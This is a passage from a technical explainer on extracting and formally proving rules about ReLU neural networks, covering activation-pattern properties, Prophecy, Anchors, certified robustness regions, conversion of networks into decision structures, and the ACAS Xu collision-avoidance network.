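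People who want to keep an ordinary trained network can instead have a solver prove rules about it one at a time, without trying to describe the whole network. Rudin's objection does not apply to a proved rule, because the rule is true of the network on every input it covers. Boxes fitted to samples are poor candidates for such proofs, which are more likely to succeed when a rule's conditions are based on which of the network's neurons are on or off.

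## Rules read from the on and off states of neurons

A ReLU network resembles a program with one "if" per neuron, because each neuron is either on or off. Software analysts often group a program's inputs by the branches they trigger. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) similarly groups a network's inputs by which neurons are on and which are off. Its rules use these activation patterns as conditions, and the researchers proved them with the solver Reluplex. Such rules suit a solver because it doesn't have to branch on any neuron whose state the condition fixes. Two of the researchers, Divya Gopinath and Corina Păsăreanu, later turned the method into the automated tool *Prophecy* with Muhammad Usman.

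### From an activation pattern to a rule

An input satisfies an activation pattern if every neuron that the pattern names is in the specified state, on or off. The remaining neurons may take either state. If σ is a pattern, F the network and P a post-condition, then "if σ, then P" is a true rule when

σ(X) ⇒ P(F(X)) for every input X.

The paper's running example has two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, two outputs and no biases. With the neurons named A to D, it computes

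A = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), B = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

C = ReLU(0.5A − 0.2B), D = ReLU(−0.5A + 0.1B)

y₁ = C − D, y₂ = D − C

and predicts class 1 if y₁ > y₂. Take the input (1, −1). In the first layer, A = ReLU(1 + 1) = 2 and B = ReLU(1 − 1) = 0. In the second, C = ReLU(0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 0) = 1 and D = ReLU(−0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 0) = ReLU(−1) = 0. The outputs are y₁ = 1 and y₂ = −1, so the network predicts class 1, with A and C on and B and D off.

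A is on exactly when x₁ − x₂ > 0, and B is off exactly when x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. For any input with the pattern "A on, B off", C = 0.5(x₁ − x₂), which is positive, and D = 0, because its total is −0.5(x₁ − x₂), which is negative. That makes y₁ positive and y₂ negative, so the network predicts class 1. The rule holds at every point of the wedge it covers, which is a quarter of the plane.

### Why fixing the feeding neurons gives a convex region

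The wedge is convex, meaning the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Gopinath and colleagues proved, working through the network layer by layer, that a pattern always describes a convex region if, for each neuron it includes, it also includes every neuron that feeds into that one, directly or through other layers. They call such a pattern an input property if it implies the post-condition.

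1. The total of a first-layer neuron is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a bias. "On" means that this sum is above zero and "off" means that it is at most zero, so either state restricts the inputs to one side of a straight boundary.
2. Once the pattern has fixed the first-layer neurons, each of them either passes its total on unchanged or outputs zero. A second-layer neuron adds up multiples of these outputs, so its total is again a weighted sum of the network's inputs plus a constant. Its state adds another straight boundary.
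3. The same argument applies to every later layer. A pattern of k neurons therefore amounts to k linear inequalities on the inputs.
4. If two points satisfy a linear inequality, so does every point on the line between them. The points that satisfy all k inequalities therefore form a convex region.

In the example, if A and B are both on, C's total is 0.5(x₁ − x₂) − 0.2(x₁ + x₂) = 0.3x₁ − 0.7x₂. Adding "C on" to the pattern adds the inequality 0.3x₁ > 0.7x₂.

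A pattern that leaves out the neurons feeding the ones it names can describe a region that isn't convex. "C off, D off" implies that the two outputs tie at zero, but it doesn't specify whether A and B are on. The input (−1, 0) satisfies the pattern, with A and B both off. So does (2, 1), where A = 1 and B = 3 give C and D totals of −0.1 and −0.2. Their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), falls outside the region because A = 0 and B = 1 give D = 0.1, which turns D on and makes the network predict class 2.

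The theorem yields a true rule from any single input without a solver. The first step is to record the state of every neuron for that input. Among inputs that share this full pattern, the network is one linear function, so "class 1 has the highest output" becomes a set of linear inequalities on the inputs, one for each competing class. Together, the pattern and these inequalities guarantee class 1. This works for any convex post-condition, but the rule may cover only the original input and a few close neighbours.

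Convexity also helps make the rules readable. Few people can make sense of "x₁ − x₂ > 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0" once there are hundreds of inputs and the weights are arbitrary decimals. Linear programming can find a box inside the region by giving each input a lowest and a highest value and moving the two as far apart as the inequalities allow. It tests each inequality at the ends of the intervals that make it hardest to satisfy. For the wedge, the lowest x₁ must be greater than the highest x₂, and the highest x₁ plus the highest x₂ must be at most zero. The box 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1, −2 ≤ x₂ ≤ −1 satisfies both conditions, because 0 > −1 and 1 − 1 = 0. The resulting rule, "If x₁ is between 0 and 1 and x₂ is between −2 and −1, then class 1", has the same form as an ECLAIRE rule, but it is true of the network because the box lies inside a region where the network always predicts class 1.

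### Why layer properties cover more inputs

A layer property is a pattern within a single hidden layer that implies the post-condition, whatever the earlier neurons do. In the example, "C on, D off" is a layer property for class 1, because y₁ = C − D is then positive. The states of A and B show which inputs it covers:

- If A is on and B is off, C is always on and D always off, so the layer property covers the entire wedge.
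- If A and B are both on, it covers the inputs with 0.3x₁ > 0.7x₂, since D is off whenever C is on.
- If A is off, C's total is −0.2B, which is never positive, so it covers nothing.

The layer property therefore covers a union of two convex regions, each of which is an input property. In larger networks, extending a layer pattern with one combination of states for all the feeding neurons also gives a convex region, which may be empty. Together, the regions for all the combinations contain exactly the inputs that satisfy the layer pattern. With k feeding neurons, there can be up to 2ᵏ regions.

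If the inputs fall evenly over a disc around the origin, "A on, B off" has a support of 25%, while "C on, D off" has about 44%, which is every input of class 1. The difference is much larger in real networks. Gopinath and colleagues extracted 22 input properties from a small digit classifier, and half of them covered 19 or fewer of the 60,000 training images. Each of their eight layer properties covered more than 3,000. Two of these eight figures are above 18,000, which is hard to believe because the dataset has only about 6,000 images of each digit. In an aircraft collision-avoidance network, a single layer property covered 109,417 recorded inputs, while 3,600 input properties from inside it together covered 5,532.

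The best layer depends on the purpose. Early layers give narrow rules that group inputs that look similar. In layers close to the output, one pattern may cover almost a whole class, so the rule adds little to the network's own answer.

### Dropping conditions from one input's pattern

The first of the paper's two algorithms finds input properties. It starts from the narrow region around a single input and widens it by removing conditions as long as the solver can still prove the rule.

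1. Run the network on an input whose output satisfies the post-condition, and record the state of every neuron.
2. Ask the solver whether this full pattern implies the post-condition. If not, add the post-condition as linear inequalities on the inputs, as described above, and stop.
3. Remove all conditions on the last hidden layer and ask again. If the rule still holds, do the same with the layer before it, and continue until removing a layer produces a counterexample. Restore that layer, which the paper calls the critical layer.
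4. Remove the critical layer's neurons one at a time, asking the solver each time. Put a neuron back if its removal leads to a counterexample.

For the input (1, −1), the full pattern is "A on, B off, C on, D off", and it implies class 1. The calculation for the wedge showed that it still implies class 1 without C and D. Removing A and B as well would leave no conditions, and the rule would fail at (0, 1), which the network assigns to class 2. The first layer is therefore critical. If the algorithm drops "A on", the remaining condition "B off" admits (−1, 0), where the outputs tie. If it drops "B off", "A on" admits (4, 3), where A = 1 and B = 7 give C = 0 and D = 0.2, and the network predicts class 2. The algorithm therefore keeps both conditions, which define the same wedge as before.

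The algorithm calls the solver at most n + m times for a network with n layers of at most m neurons each, or 20 times for ten layers of ten neurons. Finding the pattern with the fewest conditions, by contrast, could take exponentially many calls in the number of neurons. Individual calls can still be slow, and they tend to get harder as the algorithm frees more neurons.

The final pattern is minimal in the sense that removing any further condition would make the rule false or lose the guarantee of convexity, but it may not be the shortest possible. Its length can depend on the order in which the algorithm removes neurons within a layer, although Gopinath and colleagues write that this order does not matter. The pattern is minimal whatever the order. But if neuron p is enough on its own and neurons q and r are enough together, removing p first leaves q and r, while removing q first leaves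 only p.

Later work tried to find shorter patterns. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) treats a pattern as a certificate for a class if the network provably assigns every input that follows the pattern to that class, and it uses Marabou to check this. It warns that a network may not have learned the ideal pattern for a class precisely. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) proposes three ways to search for the smallest pattern that a solver can still verify. Two call the solver throughout the search, while the third uses adversarial inputs to estimate which neurons matter and calls the solver only at the end. The resulting patterns used a much smaller fraction of the neurons than earlier ones, so many of the older conditions were evidently unnecessary. The regions that the solver could verify were also up to several orders of magnitude larger.

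### Learning patterns with a decision tree

The second algorithm uses data to propose layer properties, so it needs the solver only at the end. It runs the network on many inputs and records, for each input, the on and off states of the neurons in one chosen layer and whether the output satisfies the post-condition. The paper illustrates this with five inputs and the first hidden layer of the small network.

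| Input | A | B | Class 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | on | off | yes |
| (1, 0) | on | on | yes |
| (0, 1) | off | on | no |
| (4, 3) | on | on | no |
| (1, −1) | on | off | yes |

The algorithm then trains a decision tree to predict the last column from the neuron states. Suppose the tree tests A first and B second. The inputs with A on and B off, (0, −1) and (1, −1), reach a leaf where every answer is "yes". The inputs with both neurons on, (1, 0) and (4, 3), reach a leaf with one "yes" and one "no". The algorithm discards mixed leaves and keeps pure ones, which here gives the pattern "A on, B off", with a support of two inputs. In a larger network, it sorts the patterns by support and passes them to the solver in that order. For a classifier, a single tree can predict the class itself, which gives patterns for all classes at once.

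A pure leaf shows only that no recorded input contradicts the rule. On these five rows, a program that chooses the test with the greatest information gain would start with B. Both inputs with B off are in class 1, so the program would stop splitting that branch and propose "if B is off, then class 1". This rule is false, and the solver could return (−1, 0) as a counterexample.

When a proof fails, the algorithm strengthens the pattern. It finds the other neurons in the layer that have the same state for all recorded inputs satisfying the pattern, and adds those states as conditions. Here A was on for both (0, −1) and (1, −1), so the pattern becomes "A on, B off", which the solver can prove. The stronger pattern still covers every recorded input that the weaker one did. If the proof fails again, the algorithm picks one of the recorded inputs and fixes every neuron in the layer to its state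 for that input, which can greatly reduce the support. If that fails too, it discards the pattern.

One could instead add the counterexample to the data and retrain the tree. The tree could then no longer stop after finding B off, because the table would include (−1, 0) as a "no". Gopinath and colleagues decided against this because it might take too many rounds, each with its own solver calls.

For large networks, even one solver call per pattern may be too many. The paper suggests accepting a pattern if the post-condition holds for a high enough share of the inputs that satisfy the pattern, measured on data not used to build the tree. Such patterns can be good enough for speeding up a network.

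### What the 2025 tool adds

The original program required users to edit its code for each new task and run the solver themselves. *Prophecy* handles both steps from the command line and uses Marabou as its solver instead of Reluplex. Its conditions can compare a neuron's output with any number, not only zero, as in "neuron 7 is at most 5.23". The region is still convex in the layer's values and a union of convex regions in the network's inputs. Users can also choose other post-conditions, such as "the prediction is correct".

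A solver cannot prove that a prediction is correct on new inputs, because nobody has supplied the right answers for them. In one of the tool's examples, a network estimates how loud an aerofoil is, and the tree learns which patterns go with an error below 0.192. The tool replaces this post-condition with one that a solver can prove, which requires the estimate to stay within 0.192 of the range of outputs for the training inputs that satisfy the pattern. The new condition is weaker because an estimate can meet it and still be wrong.

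Without a proof, a rule from a pure leaf may not hold on new data. Three example rules from a digit classifier had 100% precision on the training data because their leaves were pure. On held-out data, their precision was 94.7%, 100% and 80%. The rule with 80% precision was meant to recognise inputs that the network misclassifies, and only 54 training images supported it.

To prove a rule for class c, the tool collects the training inputs that satisfy it and records the lowest and highest values that each network input and each neuron in the layer takes on them. For every other class, it then uses Marabou to check whether any input within these ranges scores higher for that class than for c. If Marabou proves that no such input exists for any of the other classes, the rule holds within the ranges. This proof is about the network, but it doesn't cover every input that could satisfy the rule,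 because some can lie outside the ranges of the training data.

If some of the questions end in a counterexample or run out of time, the tool keeps the classes it has already ruled out and tries again with a narrower region. It first fixes the layer's values to those of one training input and, if necessary, then fixes the network's inputs in the same way. The tool's developers point out that the last step always succeeds, so the procedure ends. In a plain chain of layers, the step before it should always succeed too, because the output depends only on the values in the chosen layer. A complete proof is therefore informative only if it comes from the first round. Partial results can still be useful. For one digit rule, the first round ruled out six of the nine other digits before the solver ran out of time on the rest.

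Researchers have also used Prophecy's rules to monitor networks in operation, repair faulty ones, detect inputs that trigger a planted backdoor, and measure how thoroughly a set of tests exercises a network.

### Anchors, and sufficient conditions without proof

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) produces the rules most similar to these, but without looking at the neurons. It searches for a condition that is almost always enough for one particular prediction. For example, a network classified the sentence "This movie is not bad" as positive. The method found that "not" and "bad" anchor this prediction, because it almost always stays positive when random similar words replace the others.

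More precisely, let x be the input, f the model and D a way of generating random variations of x. A condition A that x satisfies is an anchor if

Pr[f(z) = f(x)] ≥ τ

for variations z drawn from D that also satisfy A. This probability is the anchor's precision, and Ribeiro and colleagues set τ to 0.95. The anchor's coverage is the share of all variations that satisfy A, so it corresponds to support.

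The search starts with an empty condition and adds one requirement at a time, keeping the ten most precise candidates at each stage. Since it can only estimate precision by querying the model, it concentrates its queries on the candidates that are hardest to tell apart. It accepts a candidate once the estimate shows, with high statistical confidence, that the precision is above τ, and returns the accepted candidate with the greatest coverage. Gopinath and colleagues' first algorithm instead starts with a full set of conditions that guarantees the answer and removes those that aren't needed for the guarantee.

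Anchors are easy to read and apply. In a study with 26 people, those who had seen one anchor correctly predicted the model's answer for 93% to 100% of the new inputs on which they felt confident enough to guess. With one explanation from LIME, which assigns a weight to each feature, the range was 57.5% to 98.1%. For small neural networks on three tabular datasets, the anchors' average precision on test data was 93.4% to 96.7%, but their average coverage was only 1.1% to 16.6%. Near the border between two classes, an anchor may need nearly all of the input's features, just as an input property may apply to only one or two known inputs.

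On the small network, the method could accept a false rule. When x₂ = −1, the network predicts class 1 for every x₁ above −1. If 98% of the generated values of x₁ are above −1, the rule "if x₂ = −1, then class 1" has a precision of 98% and counts as an anchor. A solver would reject the rule because all four neurons are off at (−2, −1) and the outputs tie.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, ran such checks on boosted trees, which are sums of many small decision trees. In a toy model that classifies animals, the anchor for a pit viper was that an animal without hair, milk, teeth or fins is a reptile. A toad also fits this description, but the model classified it as an amphibian. Across five datasets, the share of anchors with a counterexample ranged from 3.0% to 99.7% and exceeded 80% on four.

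These figures are compatible with the method's guarantee, because an anchor with a precision of 95% can have exceptions. A fairer test is to measure how common the exceptions are. Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues did this in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting* for networks whose weights and hidden-layer outputs are all either −1 or 1. Such a network can be written as a logical formula, which lets a program estimate how many of the inputs that satisfy an anchor get the predicted class. The Anchors software reported an average precision of about 0.99. Over all possible inputs, the true share was lower by an average of 0.13, 0.25 and 0.34 on the three datasets. When the researchers counted only inputs that shared at least half of the remaining features with the original, the gaps were 0.08, 0.21 and 0.20.

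Part of this gap arises because the Anchors software samples from realistic data, while the counting program gives equal weight to every combination of features, including those that never occur in practice. An anchor can therefore be reliable for ordinary inputs and still fail often on unusual ones.

A rule can be stated in terms of input features, as an anchor is, and also be proved. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (Marques-Silva, 2023) defines an explanation as a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction whatever the others are, and from which no feature can be removed without losing that guarantee. Such a set can be found by starting with all the features and trying to remove each one once, with a solver checking every attempt. One pass is enough because a feature that is necessary at one point stays necessary after further removals. Gopinath and colleagues do the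 same for activation patterns. They take an input that satisfies a proved pattern and remove its feature values one by one for as long as the remaining values still guarantee the pattern.

The resulting rules tend to be longer than anchors. In the animal example, Ignatiev and colleagues' corrected rule for the pit viper has six conditions instead of four: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. Proofs also require access to the model's internals and a solver that can handle a model of that size, and Marques-Silva calls scale the best-known limitation of this approach. Ribeiro and colleagues needed neither to compute anchors for a translation system and an image classifier, which took from a few seconds to a few minutes.

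## Certified regions, and adversarial inputs from failed proofs

If a solver proves the rule "if σ, then class c", the network assigns class c to every input that satisfies the activation pattern σ, so a change to such an input can alter its label only if it breaks the pattern. This is a robustness guarantee, but the region it covers has a different shape from the usual one, which is a ball of small changes around one image, as in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026). According to *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), robustness to adversarial inputs is the most studied property in network verification.

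### How a pattern's region differs from a ball

When distance means the largest change to any single input value, a "ball" of radius ε is a box centred on a known input and extending ε each way along every input dimension. The region of an activation pattern has no centre, and its sides are the boundaries at which neurons switch on or off. The weights therefore determine its shape, which can be narrow in one direction and unbounded in another.

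The four-neuron network from the last section has a robustness radius of 1 at the input (1, −1), because its outputs first tie at (0, 0). The ball is therefore a square with opposite corners at (0, 0) and (2, −2). The proved pattern "A on, B off" covers an unbounded wedge, so it certifies inputs very far from (1, −1), such as (0, −1000). But (1, −1) lies on the edge of this wedge, and raising x₁ to 1.01 turns B on, so the pattern misses some of the input's closest neighbours. The layer property "C on, D off" covers the wedge and the whole square except the corner (0, 0).

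A proved input property also gives a radius for each input inside it, which is the radius of the largest ball around that input that fits inside the region. Each inequality in the property compares a sum w·x + b with zero. Dividing the absolute value of that sum by the total of the absolute weights gives the largest change to each coordinate that cannot cross the boundary, and the smallest of these values is the radius. For (0, −2), both boundaries of the wedge give 2/2 = 1. For (−0.99, −1), the boundary of A gives 0.01/2 = 0.005, so a tiny change can make the outputs tie even though the input's label is guaranteed.

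### The 2019 study of handwritten digits

Gopinath and colleagues tested their method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels per image. They chose a network with 10 layers of 10 ReLU neurons, which came with the solver Reluplex, because it was simple enough for proofs. The 22 input properties and 8 layer properties mentioned in the last section come from this network.

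The input property with the most support covers 3,904 training images of the digit 6 and fixes 11 neurons, while a property for the digit 9 fixes all 100 neurons and covers a single image. The lists of input and layer properties both omit the digit 7, and the layer list also omits 2, 8 and 9.

The paper does not state how many of the 30 properties Reluplex proved, but two of the properties for the digit 6 suggest that it did not prove them all. The layer property fixes the ten neurons of the first layer, and the input property fixes those ten and one more in the second layer. Both cover 3,904 images. They almost certainly use the same first-layer states, since two different sets of states would together cover 7,808 images, more than MNIST has of any digit. The algorithm for input properties keeps a neuron only if the proof fails without it. The proof for the ten-neuron pattern therefore probably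 failed, even though no training image contradicts that pattern.

### Boxes of inputs with one label

The last section showed how linear programming can find a box inside a proved region. If loᵢ and hiᵢ are the lowest and highest values of input i, a neuron that must be off adds this condition:

Σ wᵢhiᵢ (over positive weights) + Σ wᵢloᵢ (over negative weights) + b ≤ 0

For a neuron that must be on, the two ends swap and the total must stay above zero. The linear program maximizes the sum of all the widths, Σ(hiᵢ − loᵢ), under these conditions. An MNIST image needs 1,568 unknowns, two per pixel, which is a small problem for linear programming.

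Gopinath and colleagues call the result an under-approximation box because it lies inside the region but doesn't cover all of it. Any choice of pixel values from the box's intervals is guaranteed to give the same label. They drew images with all pixels at their lowest values, all at their highest, and all at random values in between. Boxes from a single input property gave images that looked alike, while boxes from a layer property gave images of the same digit in different handwriting.

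They also computed boxes for 3,600 proved input properties of ACAS Xu, an experimental system that tells a drone which way to turn to avoid another aircraft. In one box, the network always advises that no turn is needed. This box covers distances between 38,060 and 56,778, bearings to the other aircraft between 1.48 and 1.57 radians, a relative heading of exactly −3.14, and a range for each aircraft's speed. Because the box has no width in relative heading, it guarantees nothing if the other aircraft's course differs slightly. The program keeps each box within the range of the supporting data, so if all those inputs share one heading, the box is flat in that direction. Maximising the sum of the widths also permits flat boxes, whereas maximising the volume would avoid them where possible.

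A box can also certify a wrong answer. The researchers took an image of a 1 that the network had labelled 2 and computed a box from its pattern. The network misclassifies other images in this box in the same way, and a developer could use them to investigate the error or retrain the network.

### What a failed proof returns

When a proof fails, the solver may return a counterexample. Suppose every training image that produces a certain on/off pattern in the chosen neurons is labelled 6, but the solver finds an input with the same pattern that the network labels 0. If that input also looks like a 6, it is an adversarial input.

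The solver's query doesn't require a counterexample to resemble a realistic input. In the small network, the solver could refute the false rule "if B is off, then class 1" with (−1, 0), which is fairly close to the inputs that suggested the rule, or with (−1000, −500), which is far from them. For a digit classifier, a similarly distant counterexample may be an image that no person would recognise as a digit.

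Gopinath and colleagues argue that their counterexamples are adversarial candidates because they are close, in ordinary image distance, to inputs with a different label. Their evidence is a few original images shown beside their counterexamples. They report no success rate and no comparison with standard attacks. *Prophecy* (2025) describes the same use but claims closeness only in the chosen layer's values, which is a weaker claim than closeness between images. It also does not measure how often the method succeeds.

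A standard attack such as projected gradient descent instead starts from a real image and repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that favours a wrong label, while keeping every pixel within a set distance ε of its original value. The result stays close to a real image but may not follow the pattern. Adding the distance limit to the solver's constraints restricts its search to inputs that follow the pattern and also lie within ε of a chosen image.

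### Two proofs from 2025

The MNIST network in the *Prophecy* paper has two convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, followed by layers of 32 and 10 neurons. Prophecy used the solver Marabou to prove a rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds. The rule covers 4,332 training images, which is most of the 5s.

The proof was probably quick because the rule nearly restates its conclusion. Its conditions apply to the layer of ten neurons, which appears to hold the scores for the ten digits. They require neuron 5 to be above 2,202.6 and set an upper limit on every other neuron. Eight of the nine limits are below 1,800, so those digits cannot outscore 5. The limit for 9 is 2,664, so the proof only had to rule out 9.

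The rule for the digit 2 fixes the on or off states of 15 of the 32 neurons in the earlier layer. Its support is 917 images, about 16% of the 2s. Marabou proved that inputs in the region it checked cannot get any label from 4 to 9, but timed out on 0, 1 and 3. The whole process took 20 minutes.

Like all the tool's proofs, these two cover only the ranges spanned by the training inputs that satisfy the rule. If the small network's data contain only (0, −1) and (1, −1) for the pattern "A on, B off", the check covers only the line between those two points, although the pattern holds for a quarter of the plane. Thousands of images give much wider ranges, but gaps remain. If a corner pixel is blank in every supporting image, its range is a single value, and the proof doesn't cover an image with a faint dot there, even if the neurons satisfy the rule. The tool has an option for measuring how much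 of a dataset falls inside the proved ranges, but the paper gives no figure for these two rules.

### Activation patterns as specifications

A ball around a training image rarely contains any other real image. In MNIST, two images of the same digit always differ by clearly more than 0.05 in at least one pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest radius used for MNIST in the 2021 VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools, was 0.05. Verifying the network on every ball of that radius would therefore certify almost nothing about new images. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* gives an example in which a test image of a 1 is farther from its nearest training image than an adversarial input is. Any ball around that training image large enough to include the test image would also include the adversarial input, so it could not be certified.

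The paper's method instead certifies one activation pattern per class. Few networks have a pattern that all inputs of a class and no others follow, so the method uses a δ-relaxed pattern, which at least a fraction δ of the class's training inputs must follow. To find one, the method counts how often each neuron is on for the class's training images.

1. If a neuron is on for at least a share δ of the images, the pattern includes it as "on".
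2. If it is on for at most 1 − δ of them, the pattern includes it as "off".
3. Otherwise, the pattern leaves it out.

This procedure only approximates the definition. With δ = 0.99, each neuron's state in the pattern matches its state on at least 99% of the images, but the exceptions may differ from neuron to neuron, so the whole pattern may hold for far fewer than 99%. Lowering δ adds neurons to the pattern, which makes it stricter and its region smaller. Coverage falls steeply in the paper's counts for the 10,000 MNIST test images.

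| δ | 1s that follow the pattern for 1 | All images that follow their own digit's pattern | Cases of an image following another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 99.0% | 97.5% | 208 |
| 0.99 | 84.5% | 78.2% | 24 |
| 0.95 | 40.2% | 29.2% | 1 |
| 0.90 | 11.1% | 7.8% | 0 |

For a network with 256 neurons in each layer, Marabou proved that no input can follow the pattern for the digit 1 at δ = 0.99 and get another label. The paper's headline figure of 84% coverage on MNIST is for this digit alone, and coverage for the digit 8 at the same δ is 71%. The researchers also proved that no input can follow the patterns of two different digits at δ = 0.99, but at δ = 1 they could construct inputs that followed any two patterns at once.

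The method can also combine a pattern with a ball and certify only the inputs that lie in both. The researchers tested this on seven MNIST images from the competition for which adversarial inputs were known. With the patterns for δ = 0.99, Marabou proved all seven at a radius of 0.05 and six at 0.3.

These proofs do not make the network more robust. The known adversarial inputs still exist, and the proofs succeed because those inputs do not follow the pattern. To benefit from the certificate, a user has to check whether each incoming image follows the pattern and treat those that don't as uncertified. At δ = 0.99, about 22% of ordinary test images would fail this check.

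The CIFAR-10 network, which sorts small colour photographs into ten classes, had 2,568 ReLU neurons, and no usable pattern existed at δ = 1. The researchers again took seven images with known adversarial inputs, but tested each against only one wrong label, as the competition did. The table shows for how many images the proof succeeded.

| Radius | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
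| 0.012 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.024 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.12 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The middle entry should be 4, because Marabou timed out at a radius of 0.024 on two images that it then proved at 0.12, and a proof for the larger ball also covers the smaller one. The paper describes the ball with the tenfold larger radius as 10³⁰⁷² times bigger, since a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. That figure compares the two full balls, but the certified region is only the part of the larger ball where inputs follow the pattern, and that part may be very small.

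### Smaller patterns and larger regions

The three search methods in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* start from these patterns and remove neurons.

- Coarsen tries to drop each neuron in turn and puts it back if the proof fails, so it needs one solver call per neuron.
- StochCoarsen drops many neurons at random. If s neurons are needed, it keeps each neuron with probability e^(−1/s), so all s survive in about 37% of attempts. Each successful proof shrinks the set of neurons that remain to be tested.
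- OptAdvPrune runs standard attacks on the training images and keeps the neurons whose states in the adversarial inputs contradict the pattern. It then asks the solver to check the result.

For the digit 0 in the same kind of MNIST network, the results were as follows.

| Method | Neurons in pattern | Solver calls | Test images covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pattern | 751 | 1 | 71.5% |
| OptAdvPrune | 618 | 15 | 81.3% |
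| StochCoarsen | 532 | 33 | 93.0% |
| Coarsen | 480 | 751 | 98.8% |

StochCoarsen gets most of the improvement with a small fraction of the work. For the digit 1, Coarsen raised coverage from 70.1% to 98.6%. That is almost as high as the coverage of the earlier paper's δ = 1 pattern, which was too loose to exclude every other label even within a ball of radius 0.2. The 70.1% starting figure is puzzling because the earlier paper reported about 84% coverage for the digit 1 at the same δ. The later paper says its starting patterns are consistent with the earlier results and does not explain the difference.

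The paper also counts a pattern as verified if the solver proves it only where it overlaps with a ball, which is much weaker than a proof for the whole region. Each solver call had a five-minute limit, and Coarsen kept a neuron whenever a call timed out, so even the shortest patterns may contain unnecessary conditions.

The paper estimates that the regions for MNIST grew in volume by factors of up to 10⁹. The change per pixel can still be small, because in 784 dimensions, widening every pixel's interval by 2.7% is enough to multiply the volume by 10⁹. The estimate also comes from a box that may extend outside the region. The program builds the box by starting at one training image and changing one pixel at a time until the pattern breaks, but changing several pixels together can break it sooner. The boxes that Gopinath and colleagues computed don't have this problem.

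The researchers also estimated patterns for VGG-19, an image classifier that is too large for current solvers. For each image in its five largest classes that followed its class's pattern, they used attacks to make 100 adversarial versions. None of these versions followed the pattern, so checking the neurons for it would have caught them all. However, the attacks were not designed to preserve the pattern. A counterexample from a failed proof always follows the pattern, so it would pass this check.

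### Turning a whole network into a decision structure

Each proved pattern describes part of a network, but one can also convert the entire network into a decision tree that computes exactly the same function. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that such a tree exists for every feed-forward ReLU network, confirming Aytekin's 2022 observation. *Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations* (2023) describes a construction called a typed affine decision structure (an affine function is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant).

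1. Write the total of the first neuron as an affine function of the inputs, and add a test of whether it is at least zero.
2. On the "yes" branch, keep the total. On the "no" branch, replace it with zero.
3. Do the same for the next neuron on both branches, and continue through all the layers. On any branch, every neuron's total is still an affine function of the network's inputs.
4. At the end of each path, store the affine function that gives the network's outputs.

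The program can then delete paths that no input can follow and merge identical parts. The small network's four neurons allow 16 combinations of on and off, but only six can occur. Since y₂ = −y₁, one output is enough to describe each of these six combinations.

| Tests | y₁ | Class |
|---|---|---|
| A on, B off | 0.5(x₁ − x₂) | 1 |
| A on, B on, 0.3x₁ > 0.7x₂ | 0.3x₁ − 0.7x₂ | 1 |
| A on, B on, 0.6x₂ > 0.4x₁ | 0.4x₁ − 0.6x₂ | 2 |
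| A on, B on, neither inequality true | 0 | tie |
| A off, B on | −0.1(x₁ + x₂) | 2 |
| A off, B off | 0 | tie |

Every path is an input property, and together the paths cover every possible input. Anything proved about the structure is therefore true of the original network. *The power of typed affine decision structures* (Nolte, Schlüter et al., 2023) uses this to check robustness. The method restricts the structure to a ball around an image and adds tests that find the largest output. The network is robust in that ball exactly when all the remaining paths lead to the same class. If some lead to another class, those paths describe every adversarial input in the ball, whereas a solver normally returns only one.

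The difficulty is that the number of paths can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even after the program deletes the impossible ones, because each neuron can split every path that reaches it. The neurons' boundaries can also cross in more ways when the input has more dimensions. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) extends exact conversion to other activation functions made of straight pieces. Its method can handle curved functions only by approximating them with straight pieces, which may add many more regions.

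Nolte and colleagues found that direct conversion worked only for quite small MNIST networks, even within a ball, so they used principal component analysis to replace the 784 pixels with a few inputs. Each input measures how strongly an image contains a typical pattern of light and dark. Their network had five layers of ten neurons. The structure around one image had 51 nodes with two inputs, and the structure around another had about 4,600 with six.

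Searching only among images that differ from the original along these few patterns can find real adversarial inputs for an unmodified network, but a failed search doesn't rule out adversarial inputs in other directions. To get a full guarantee, Nolte and colleagues made the reduction a permanent part of the network. Since the images have 784 pixels, changing each pixel by at most ε moves each reduced input by at most √784 ε = 28ε. A proof for a radius of 0.28 in the reduced space therefore guarantees a radius of at least 0.01 in pixel space.

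That guarantee applies to the modified network, and the modification can greatly reduce accuracy. Accuracy on test images was about 46% for networks trained on two reduced inputs, about 74% for those trained on six, and 91% for a network that received all the pixels. It reached about 90% with several dozen reduced inputs, but the largest structure the researchers measured had only six.

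## Splitting a safety proof at a hidden layer

A layer property can also split a safety proof in two when it is too hard for a solver to do in one step. Gopinath and colleagues tried this on ACAS Xu, the drone collision-avoidance system from the last section.

### The collision-avoidance network

ACAS Xu belongs to ACAS X, a family of systems that the US Federal Aviation Administration is developing. It takes seven inputs:

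- the distance to the other aircraft, in feet
- the bearing θ, which is the other aircraft's direction relative to the drone's heading, in radians
- the relative heading ψ, which is the angle between the two aircraft's headings
- the drone's speed, in feet per second
- the other aircraft's speed
- τ, the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation
- the previous advisory

The five possible advisories are clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system scores each advisory and chooses the one with the lowest score.

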